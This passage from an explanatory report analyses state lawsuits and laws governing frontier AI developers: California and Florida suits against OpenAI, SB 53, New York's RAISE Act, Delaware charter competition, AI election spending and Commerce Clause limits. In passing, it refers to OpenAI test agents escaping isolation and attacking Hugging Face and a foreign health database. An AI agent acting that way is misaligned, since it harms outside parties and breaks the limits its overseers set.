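| Who is at risk | Anyone who relies on connected computers | ChatGPT users and people they harm | Mainly ChatGPT users |
| Legal grounds | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, negligence and others | No claims yet |
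| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $10,000 if willful | None yet |

Florida's deception claim is easier to connect to consumers, because Floridians saw the advertisements and then used the product. Its nuisance claim is harder to support. People choose to use ChatGPT, and much of the harm comes from what they do afterward, so OpenAI can use more of the argument that succeeded in Oklahoma.

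Uthmeier also disclaimed any federal claim. This should help him keep the case in Florida state court, since a company can often move a case to federal court if it depends on federal law. Uthmeier, who signed the August letter, is a Republican, while Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, so officials of both parties are using general state law against OpenAI.

### What an order would do outside California

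A court order binds a company wherever its servers are. If a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to have people monitor every hacking test and to let an outside expert first check that the test environment was isolated, OpenAI could not avoid the order by moving the tests to Texas. The judge could hold it in contempt for trying.

Better isolation would protect a foreign health database and Hugging Face, which has its head office in New York, as much as a company in Los Angeles.

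Uthmeier asks the court for a more local order, one that would stop the alleged practices "in the State of Florida". He wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without verified parental consent, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. OpenAI could verify parental consent only for Floridians, though it might find a national system simpler.

OpenAI might object that section 17200 does not regulate conduct in other states. The California Supreme Court applied that limit in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) to work that nonresident employees did outside California. But Bonta can reply that OpenAI's managers planned the tests and made their safety promises in San Francisco. This makes his case easier than one against a developer with no office in California. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other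 Equitable Relief* does, however, rely partly on section 17200 in suing two Florida companies.

The order would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Google could keep their own testing practices, though they would probably read it closely. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, want to close this gap. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), prepared that November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes count its spending to counter the practice as such a loss, so the groups may meet this requirement.

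A court order that is too strict could make testing worse. To find out the most a model can do, a developer has to switch off some of the safeguards that would make it refuse. A judge who banned this would prevent some accidents, but OpenAI would know less about a model before releasing it. Requiring strong isolation and quick reports of any escape would be more useful.

### Regulation by lawsuit

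Critics object that lawsuits like these make policy in court. When a teenager's parents sued OpenAI, they asked for orders that included mandatory age verification for ChatGPT. Hyperdimensional's essay *For All Issues So Triable* praised their complaint as well reasoned but argued that these orders amounted to public policy. A legislature can hear from privacy groups, schools and other companies before it decides on such a rule, while a judge hears mainly from the two sides.

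The objection that OpenAI lacked notice is even stronger in Bonta's case. California had no rule on how well developers should isolate an AI agent or how many people should watch it. The legislature wrote a safety law for these companies in 2025 and left incidents like this one out of its reporting rules. Bonta, an elected official, now wants large penalties for practices that nobody had clearly defined as illegal when OpenAI followed them.

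Supporters can answer that general laws have always worked this way. A trucking company does not need a special statute to know it should check its brakes. Breaking into someone's computers was already a crime, and OpenAI had warned for years about cyberattacks by AI. Bonta also relies partly on OpenAI's own policies, and its managers cannot plausibly claim they were unaware of those.

SB 53 probably does not protect OpenAI either. Under the California Supreme Court's 1999 *Cel-Tech* decision, nobody can use section 17200 to challenge conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted. But the court distinguished permitting conduct from merely not prohibiting it. The legislature did not require a report of the Hugging Face incident, but that does not mean it permitted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

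The reply is strongest on the deception claim, since a company knows what it has promised. It is weaker where Bonta calls a test "unfair" without citing a broken promise or another law. A penalty there would punish OpenAI for guessing wrong about what counts as unfair. If the court instead issued an order about future tests, OpenAI would at least know what to do.

Companies that are harmed could also sue for negligence, and some scholars want to make that easier. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes that if a model's behavior is closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, the case should reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan also warns that liability suits have "limitations and pathologies" as a way of governing AI.

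Bonta and OpenAI may well settle before a trial. A settlement could improve OpenAI's tests years sooner than a final judgment, but no court would have decided which testing practices are unfair or amount to a nuisance. Other developers would have to guess which ones are from the terms OpenAI accepted.

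## How a state rule comes to apply worldwide

A state rule can spread much further than a court order against one company if developers find it simplest to follow the rule everywhere or if other governments copy it. David Vogel, a Berkeley professor who studied environmental regulation, named this the California effect.

Vogel's main example is car emissions, as Ma and Woods explained on public radio in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022). Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. It was often cheaper for carmakers to build only a clean car than to also build a dirtier one for everyone else. They could hardly abandon California, which accounted for about an eighth of U.S. consumer spending in 2020. In the 1970s German carmakers, which sold many cars in California, also pressed European authorities to adopt similar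 standards.

Bradford (2014), a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union in *Exporting Standards* and called it the Brussels effect. Bradford distinguishes two ways a rule can spread. It spreads *de facto* when companies apply it everywhere although no other government requires them to. It spreads *de jure* when other governments write it into their own laws, often because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs.

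The evidence that strict rules spread is better for cars than for pollution in general. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports that developing countries tend to raise their emission standards when they export cars to countries with stricter ones. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994, and found that California's example played a minor role at best. California's success with cars therefore doesn't prove that its AI rules will spread.

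### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a rule spreads worldwide only if five conditions hold. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable, and the rule must be strict. The people or things the rule regulates must not be able to leave easily, and companies must find it impractical to treat one market differently from the rest.

How much a market matters to a company depends on how much the company sells there. An EU directive on scrapping old cars hardly affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Korean and Japanese ones. Similarly, OpenAI and Google could not easily give up the California market, while a Chinese developer with most of its customers at home might lose little by leaving.

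Regulatory capacity is California's weak point. Bradford includes in it the power to shut a company out of the market. SB 53 does not provide that power, whereas the European Commission can order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. California also has no regular way to check compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out. The California Department of Technology, which has to recommend updates to the law's definitions, collected public suggestions through an online form.

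The strictest rule spreads because a company that follows it usually satisfies the laxer ones too. California gave up much of its strictness when it replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank FPF. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

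The EU is now stricter than California in most respects. Its heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded California's threshold and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show they comply with the AI Act, also gives them only two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

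California is stricter than the EU about publication. Under the EU code, developers send their full framework to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires a public framework that also covers models used only inside the company. Bradford points out that when two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, a company that cannot separate its markets may end up following a combination of rules stricter than either jurisdiction's own.

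A rule based on sales is hard to escape because California's consumers are unlikely to leave the state to use a less regulated chatbot. Companies can move their head offices, however, and some have threatened to leave over regulation. According to USSC, an Australian research center, California hosts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Its AI rules therefore apply mostly to local companies, unlike its car rules.

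### Which duties a company can confine to one state

The last condition is that the product or conduct be indivisible. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that offering two versions of an AI system may require "early forking", in which the developer changes something fundamental early in development and then maintains both versions. They expected the EU's rules on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity to be among the most likely to spread for this reason.

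| Duty | Where it comes from | Can a developer confine it to one state? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | No, because anyone can read it and it covers the whole company |
| Assess a model's catastrophic risks | California, New York, Illinois | Rarely, because the same model is on sale everywhere |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois | No, because the auditor checks the company's whole framework |
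| Report serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Yes, because the report goes to one state's agency |
| Remind minors that a chatbot is software | California (SB 243) | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Check users' ages | Various state laws | Yes, by checking where the user is |

*California Dreaming*, a commentary by the Singapore law firm TSMP, predicts that SB 53 and SB 243 will influence AI products far outside the United States. That is plausible for SB 53 but doubtful for SB 243's reminders. Siegmann and Anderljung, however, saw a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread, since removing them elsewhere might look dishonest.

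A single document can still make promises that apply in only one jurisdiction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers both California and the EU, but some of it applies only in Europe. OpenAI promises to update its report if it finds that its reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the European code, and a U.S. company for complying with SB 53.

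### What developers changed after January 2026

All five leading American developers had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen promised to do so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. Several also expanded theirs that year to cover subjects such as manipulation and misalignment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

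The law does not seem to have led companies to publish safety frameworks if they had never done so voluntarily. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had none. They may not have been violating SB 53, because their models may fall below its threshold.

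*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares the frameworks' content in the most detail. It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies, with six revisions from before 1 January 2026 and six from after. Zhu counted 52 commitments added in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones. But Meta's revision added 57 of the 121, and the other five later revisions added 64 between them.

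Developers also kept loosening their existing commitments. Of the material changes to those commitments, 78% before 2026 and 72% in 2026 weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The difference of six percentage points means little, because Claude models did much of the classifying and no second person classified the changes independently.

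Meta's revision is the one most likely to have been influenced by law. Its earlier framework dealt with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control, a risk that SB 53 and the EU code both cover.

xAI's revision points the other way. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the company made 44 material changes to its framework, and 24 of them loosened a commitment. Zhu found no published account of the changes, although SB 53 requires one when a change is material. Zhu's definition of a material change is not the statute's, but 44 such changes would be hard to dismiss as minor. Unless xAI explained them somewhere Zhu missed, it appears to have ignored one of the law's simplest duties.

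### How much the European code explains

The EU published its code in July 2025, less than six months before SB 53 took effect, so the timing of a change rarely shows which of them caused it. The wording can be better evidence. OpenAI's framework uses California's figures, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

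Other parts of the framework seem to follow the EU code. The framework has a category for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. The EU code requires signatories to consider this risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update, which combines the EU's changelog requirement with California's deadline.

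Both laws therefore seem to have changed what OpenAI wrote, but the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk ratings makes it less clear that the laws changed what the company does.

CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which many of the same companies, researchers and advocates worked on the European and American rules at the same time. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California Report and was vice chair of a working group on the EU code. CSIS doubts that Europe simply exported its approach. President Biden had also already used California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order.

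### Which governments have copied the text

New York is the clearest case of a state copying California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with definitions and duties quite different from California's, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. They introduced the amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it in March. *The new frontier*, an analysis by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan for the privacy association IAPP, calls this "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", a term named after California's capital.

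The California effect normally spreads a stricter rule, but California's text led New York to weaken its law overall. New York's original act, which was stricter than California's, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act has no such ban, and its maximum fines are 90% lower, though New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents.

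Illinois instead copied most of the shared definitions and added audits. Dunne (2026) argues in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three states' laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That is most likely for audits, since an auditor can't examine only the Illinois part of a safety framework.

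Other legislatures have borrowed less or have not yet passed their bills. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require audits too, but it identifies developers by how much they spend on computing. Both bills were pending when CSIS completed its study in June 2026. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Dunne, would turn the three states' approach into national law. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that California's AI rules might influence federal ones in this way.

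No foreign country appears to have enacted SB 53's text, although Newsom has encouraged other jurisdictions to use it as a blueprint, according to USSC.

### Whether the laws changed much

A skeptic can argue that the states mostly wrote down what the companies were already doing. CSIS found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. SB 53 itself, as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), describes publishing a framework as an industry best practice. Anthropic said the law formalized practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". California has had little influence over the companies if they would have published the same documents anyway.

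Anthropic answered that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning these practices later, when competition grew or models became more capable. That effect would show up when a company kept an expensive promise it would otherwise have dropped, not as a sudden change in January 2026.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. However, Anthropic's pledge was in its voluntary policy, not its SB 53 framework, so the finding does not show that companies would weaken commitments made under the law as readily.

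If Anthropic's promises lasted longer in its legal framework than similar ones did in its voluntary policy, the law would probably deserve some credit. Outsiders cannot make this comparison properly. Zhu reports that Anthropic issued four versions of the framework between December 2025 and July 2026 and has withdrawn the first three.

A company that had never published a framework voluntarily would provide stronger evidence of the state laws' effect. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold once its affiliates are counted. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, offered it to Californians and then published its first framework, habit could not explain the decision, though the EU code might. If Congress overrode the state laws, whether developers kept publishing would also be informative.

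Illinois's audits may provide the clearest test of a state's influence worldwide, because neither the other states nor the EU requires the same annual check. If developers first hire outside auditors in 2028 and fix the problems they find in models sold worldwide, Illinois will have caused much of the change. Anthropic had already committed to some third-party audits by July 2026, so its competitors' behavior will be better evidence.

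## Whether states compete standards down or up

A strict state rule spreads only if companies would rather follow it than leave the state. Where they can leave easily, states may loosen their rules to attract or keep them. Scholars call this regulatory competition and disagree about whether it makes the law better or worse.

### Three theories of competition between governments

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that competition among local governments could serve residents well. If towns offer different mixtures of taxes and services, a family that wants good schools can choose a town with higher taxes, and a retired couple can choose one with lower taxes. But Tiebout assumed that no town's choices affected its neighbors. That assumption fails for AI, because a model trained in one state can do damage in all the others.

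In 1974, William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that competition for corporate charters was a "race for the bottom." Managers largely decide where a company incorporates, and Delaware depends on the fees. Cary concluded that Delaware wrote its law to please managers at stockholders' expense, which pushed other states to do the same. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

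Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that if Delaware law helped managers take money from stockholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could profit by taking one over and moving it to a state with better law. Managers would therefore tend to choose a state whose law made their companies more valuable.

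Later research has not clearly shown either of them to be right. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar ones elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that this advantage had existed only among smaller companies and had disappeared after 1996. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted in 2002 that there was much of a race, since few other states seriously tried to attract public companies. Reincorporation Tracker's *References & Further Reading* lists later work in the debate, including Michal Barzuza's research on Nevada, which offered managers almost complete protection from liability, and a 2023 article in which Rhee called Delaware corporate law irrelevant.

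Most of this research measures effects on investors. People outside the company have no say in the market for charters. If weak duties for directors led an AI company to release a model that helped criminals steal $10 billion from hospitals, its share price should fall by roughly what investors expected the company to lose. That may be very little if the hospitals cannot prove negligence. So even if Winter was right, a law that is good for investors could be bad for hospitals. The hospitals can still sue under ordinary injury law, which a company cannot escape by reincorporating.

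### What a company can move

An AI developer can move its charter, its head office or its sales, and each move escapes a different basis of authority.

| Move | Main cost | Authority it escapes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter to another state | Legal work and usually a stockholder vote | Incorporation | State safety laws, consumer law and injury law |
| Head office and staff out of California | Disruption and lost employees | Headquarters | California's rules for companies that do business there |
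| Sales out of a state | All revenue from that state | Sales in the state | Suits over harm the model still causes there |

None of these moves releases charitable assets. They also explain why Cary's argument does not apply easily to AI safety law. A corporation can choose one state's corporate law and avoid that of the other forty-nine, but each state where it sells products can apply its own product rules. Even if Texas offered OpenAI a friendlier charter, the company would still have to follow California's rules while doing business with Californians.

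### Delaware's revenue and its rivals

Delaware's government took in $2.05 billion from business entities and related filings in fiscal year 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. That is roughly $2,000 for each resident. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* estimates that such revenue makes up 25–30% of the state's budget, while *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) gives a figure of more than a third. The two estimates probably count different taxes and fees.

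No single AI developer contributes much of this income. WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers* puts the maximum annual tax on a corporation at $200,000, or $250,000 for the largest filers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta therefore pay at most $1 million a year combined for their parent companies, about 0.05% of the total. Delaware could easily afford to lose all four, but it could not afford to lose the thousands of other companies that might follow them.

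That fear became serious in early 2024, when the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk moved SpaceX's charter from Delaware to Texas the next month, and Tesla's followed in June. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware gained four large public companies through reincorporation in 2022 and 2023, then lost a net 11 from the start of 2024 to mid-2025.

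Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with SB 21, which Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes as designed to counter talk of an exodus. The act protects most deals between a company and its controlling stockholder if a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested stockholders approves them. A deal that meets the conditions is safe from both damages and court orders (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation is probably a controlling stockholder because it appoints the company's board.

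SB 21 also limited which internal records stockholders can demand, which may matter more for AI safety. A stockholder who suspects that directors ignored a warning usually needs documents to write a convincing complaint. The act mostly limits these requests to formal records, such as minutes and materials given to the board. If management kept a safety memo from the directors, the stockholder would have a stronger case but more trouble getting the memo.

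Stockholders challenged SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the act did not unconstitutionally take power from the Court of Chancery or eliminate existing claims, according to Reed Smith. The same court had restored Musk's pay package two months earlier. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, describes these decisions as part of an effort to protect the state's pro-business reputation.

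The evidence is more mixed than Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, suggested when she said SB 21 had "really helped to settle everyone’s potential anxiety" (Spotlight Delaware (2026)). Boies Schiller Flexner counted twelve public companies that left the state in the two months after the act passed, though most had presumably decided earlier. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, counted 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas in the first half of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025. Not all of those companies came from Delaware, and the lawyers Anderson interviewed saw no mass exodus. But WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data* reports that state forecasters expect no growth in incorporation revenue in fiscal 2027 or 2028.

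Nevada competes partly on price. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a small company that wanted to move there, told its stockholders that annual fees of $650 would replace a $200,000 tax in Delaware. Nevada also generally holds directors liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law.

Texas opened a specialized business court in 2024, and a 2025 law, SB 29, wrote the business judgment rule into statute, as Husch Blackwell explains. SB 29 also lets a listed company require stockholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of stock. Delaware sets no minimum stake for such suits at an ordinary corporation.

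### The charters of AI companies

SpaceX moved its incorporation out of Delaware because of a dispute over Musk's pay, two years before it owned an AI developer. Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada, not Delaware, in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, so its managers had a duty to weigh a public benefit. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, which ended the duty without a move to another state. SpaceX absorbed xAI's parent company in February 2026 and went public that June as a Texas corporation.

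Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds many AI startups, moved its main company from Delaware to Nevada in 2025 and urged startups to consider leaving too. The law firm Foley & Lardner also lists Tempus AI, which makes medical software, among the companies that chose Nevada. If founders follow Andreessen Horowitz's advice, Delaware may have less say over the next generation of AI developers.

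The current leaders in AI have stayed in Delaware. OpenAI created its public benefit corporation there seven months after SB 21 passed, and Anthropic went public as a Delaware corporation. No frontier developer appears to have changed its state of incorporation because of AI rules, and leaving Delaware would have gained it little, since the state has no frontier AI statute.

### OpenAI's reported threat to leave California

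In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the new structure, according to The Decoder. The Journal described relocation as a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist (2025). Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reported that OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", a statement that does not rule out earlier discussions among executives.

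The threat was probably weak as a legal tactic. Leaving would not have released the nonprofit's assets from their charitable purpose, and Delaware's attorney general would have kept her authority over the nonprofit wherever its offices were. A move might also have taken longer than investors were willing to wait.

Keeping staff would have been an even bigger problem. Many AI researchers live around San Francisco, and California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A researcher who did not want to move to Austin could have joined Anthropic the next week.

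But a weak legal threat can still have political value. A governor or attorney general does not want voters to blame him for losing thousands of well-paid jobs, even if the company would suffer more. Rob Bonta evidently cared about this, since in the 2025 memorandum he got OpenAI to promise to stay. Outsiders cannot tell whether he gave up anything in return.

Musk showed that a founder with enough control can carry out a threat to leave a state. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX would move its head office from California to Texas, and blamed a California law that stops schools from requiring teachers to tell parents about a child's gender identity. AI safety rules played no part in the decision, and the move did little to free xAI from SB 53.

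### Withholding models from a state

Companies have withheld technology from particular states before, though they gave up little by doing so. Meta switched off some augmented-reality filters in Texas and Illinois in 2022 because of those states' biometric data laws. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi, a small part of its audience, rather than comply with an age-verification law.

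No frontier developer appears to have withheld a model from any U.S. state because of a safety statute. California is too valuable to abandon, and even a smaller market would be expensive to lose. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. If Illinois supplied only 1% of that, Anthropic would lose almost $200 million a year by leaving the state, far more than an annual audit should cost.

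A partial withdrawal would not help much either. A developer that withheld its newest model from Illinois but kept selling older frontier models there would still need a safety framework and an auditor. Withholding makes more sense when a rule applies to one product or feature, as with Meta's filters.

### Competition through politics

Companies that stay can still try to change the law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Eight California members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill, partly because they thought it neglected existing harms such as misinformation and discrimination. He vetoed it, though possibly for other reasons.

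The industry then began to spend heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, favors lighter regulation. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists contributions of $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

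Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safety rules, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic gave $20 million of this but restricted it to educating the public about AI policy. By June, the safety side's super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million from the industry side (Fortune (2026)).

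The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June. He said the spending had drawn attention to AI, but other legislators may have concluded that writing a strict bill can hurt their careers.

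Technology money probably had its biggest effect in races for the California legislature. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on them. Grow California, a committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Both groups backed moderate Democrats against more progressive ones, and at least nine Democrats with business support won seats.

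In one district in Orange and Los Angeles counties, interest groups spent $9.2 million to attack Ada Briceño, a labor leader, and promote Mark Pulido, a city councilmember. Briceño had led her nearest Democratic rival in internal polls and blamed the spending for her defeat in the primary. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) point out in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that an individual could give a candidate only $5,900 per election. Briceño's supporters therefore could not easily have matched the $9.2 million with direct donations.

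The industry did worse in federal races that November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connects Democratic victories partly to anger over data centers. A few million dollars can introduce an unknown candidate to a whole Assembly district, but voters in a well-known federal contest have many other reasons to choose a candidate.

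It is too early to say what the winners in California will do about AI. They take their seats on 7 December, and their backers also care about cryptocurrency, data centers and short-term rentals. Many of the winners may well support SB 53 as it is and vote against anything stricter.

### How states settled on a moderate law

No state appears to have repealed its frontier AI law to attract developers, as some probably would if states were racing to the bottom on AI safety. Texas and Montana come closest to advertising lighter regulation. A 2025 Texas law lets companies test AI products for up to 36 months with some state rules relaxed, and Montana created a "right to compute" that limits regulation of computing. But a developer in either state would still have to follow California's rules on the models it offers to Californians.

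There has not been much of a race to the top either. California replaced a strict bill with a milder one, and New York cut its law back to match California's. Only Illinois went clearly further, by adding audits.

The record best supports the view that states converge on a moderate text. In late 2025 the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objected that New York and Michigan used training costs to decide which companies to cover, while California used computing power and revenue. It called for states to align their definitions, and New York did so a few months later. Convergence let legislators borrow a text that a governor had already signed, and it let companies work with one set of definitions.

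The law's text is not a neutral compromise. The companies had little need to leave California because they had already helped defeat the bill that would have cost them most. They also have little reason to leave over a law with such small fines. If a state banned dangerous releases or made developers pay for all the damage their models caused, a threat to leave might be more believable.

Corporate law comes closer to the downward competition Cary described. Delaware lawmakers feared losing companies, so they gave controlling stockholders more protection from lawsuits, and the state's courts upheld the change. Winter's followers could answer that clearer rules also help investors by reducing wasteful litigation. Both sides are debating what is good for investors, so neither has to consider whether someone harmed by an AI model would have chosen the same rules.

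## What the Constitution lets a state do beyond its borders

Delaware can change the duties of Delaware corporations' directors in San Francisco with little constitutional risk, but California takes a bigger risk when it regulates models that companies may train in Texas and sell in Ohio. Opponents of state AI laws argue mainly that these laws interfere with interstate commerce and violate companies' freedom of speech by making them publish information. No court appears to have ruled on California's SB 53, so its prospects depend on how judges have treated other laws.

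### Three limits on state power over commerce

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause, and it takes three forms.

A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to protect its own. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down laws in Michigan and New York that let local wineries ship wine directly to customers but made this difficult or illegal for wineries in other states.

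A law that treats everyone alike can still impose an undue burden on interstate commerce. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), such a law is invalid if that burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, a melon grower successfully challenged an Arizona order to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of just across the border in California. The grower would have had to spend about $200,000 on a packing plant, and Arizona would have gained little beyond having its name on the crates.

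States also may not control business that takes place wholly outside their borders. *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) concerned a Connecticut law that made brewers promise not to charge more there than in neighboring states. A brewer's price in Connecticut therefore limited the discounts it could offer in Massachusetts, and the Court struck the law down. The Court also condemned laws whose practical effect was to control commerce in other states. Read broadly, that passage would threaten any state rule that companies find easiest to follow nationwide.

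### What the pork case changed

The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens or their offspring. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but raise few pigs, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere.

The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case. They argued that, under *Healy* and similar decisions, a law was almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. All nine justices disagreed, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion read the older cases as involving states that tried to favor their own residents over their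 neighbors.

The justices could not agree on the *Pike* claim.

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly claim a substantial burden? | Could judges weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in a suitable case | Uphold the law |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

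Five justices thought the burden might be substantial, but California still won because one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, did not think judges could compare the producers' costs with the law's moral and health benefits. The four dissenters only wanted a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim, as a Federalist Society summary explains. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, incorrectly write that the dissenters would have struck the law down.

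Little is left of the rule in *Healy*. Denning (2023) subtitled a paper on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* "Extraterritoriality Is Dead", which is only a slight exaggeration. But in 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states. American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, concedes in a memo that the status of laws between Minnesota's and California's pork rule is "less clear". Most AI safety laws fall in that middle range.

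### SB 53 under each limit

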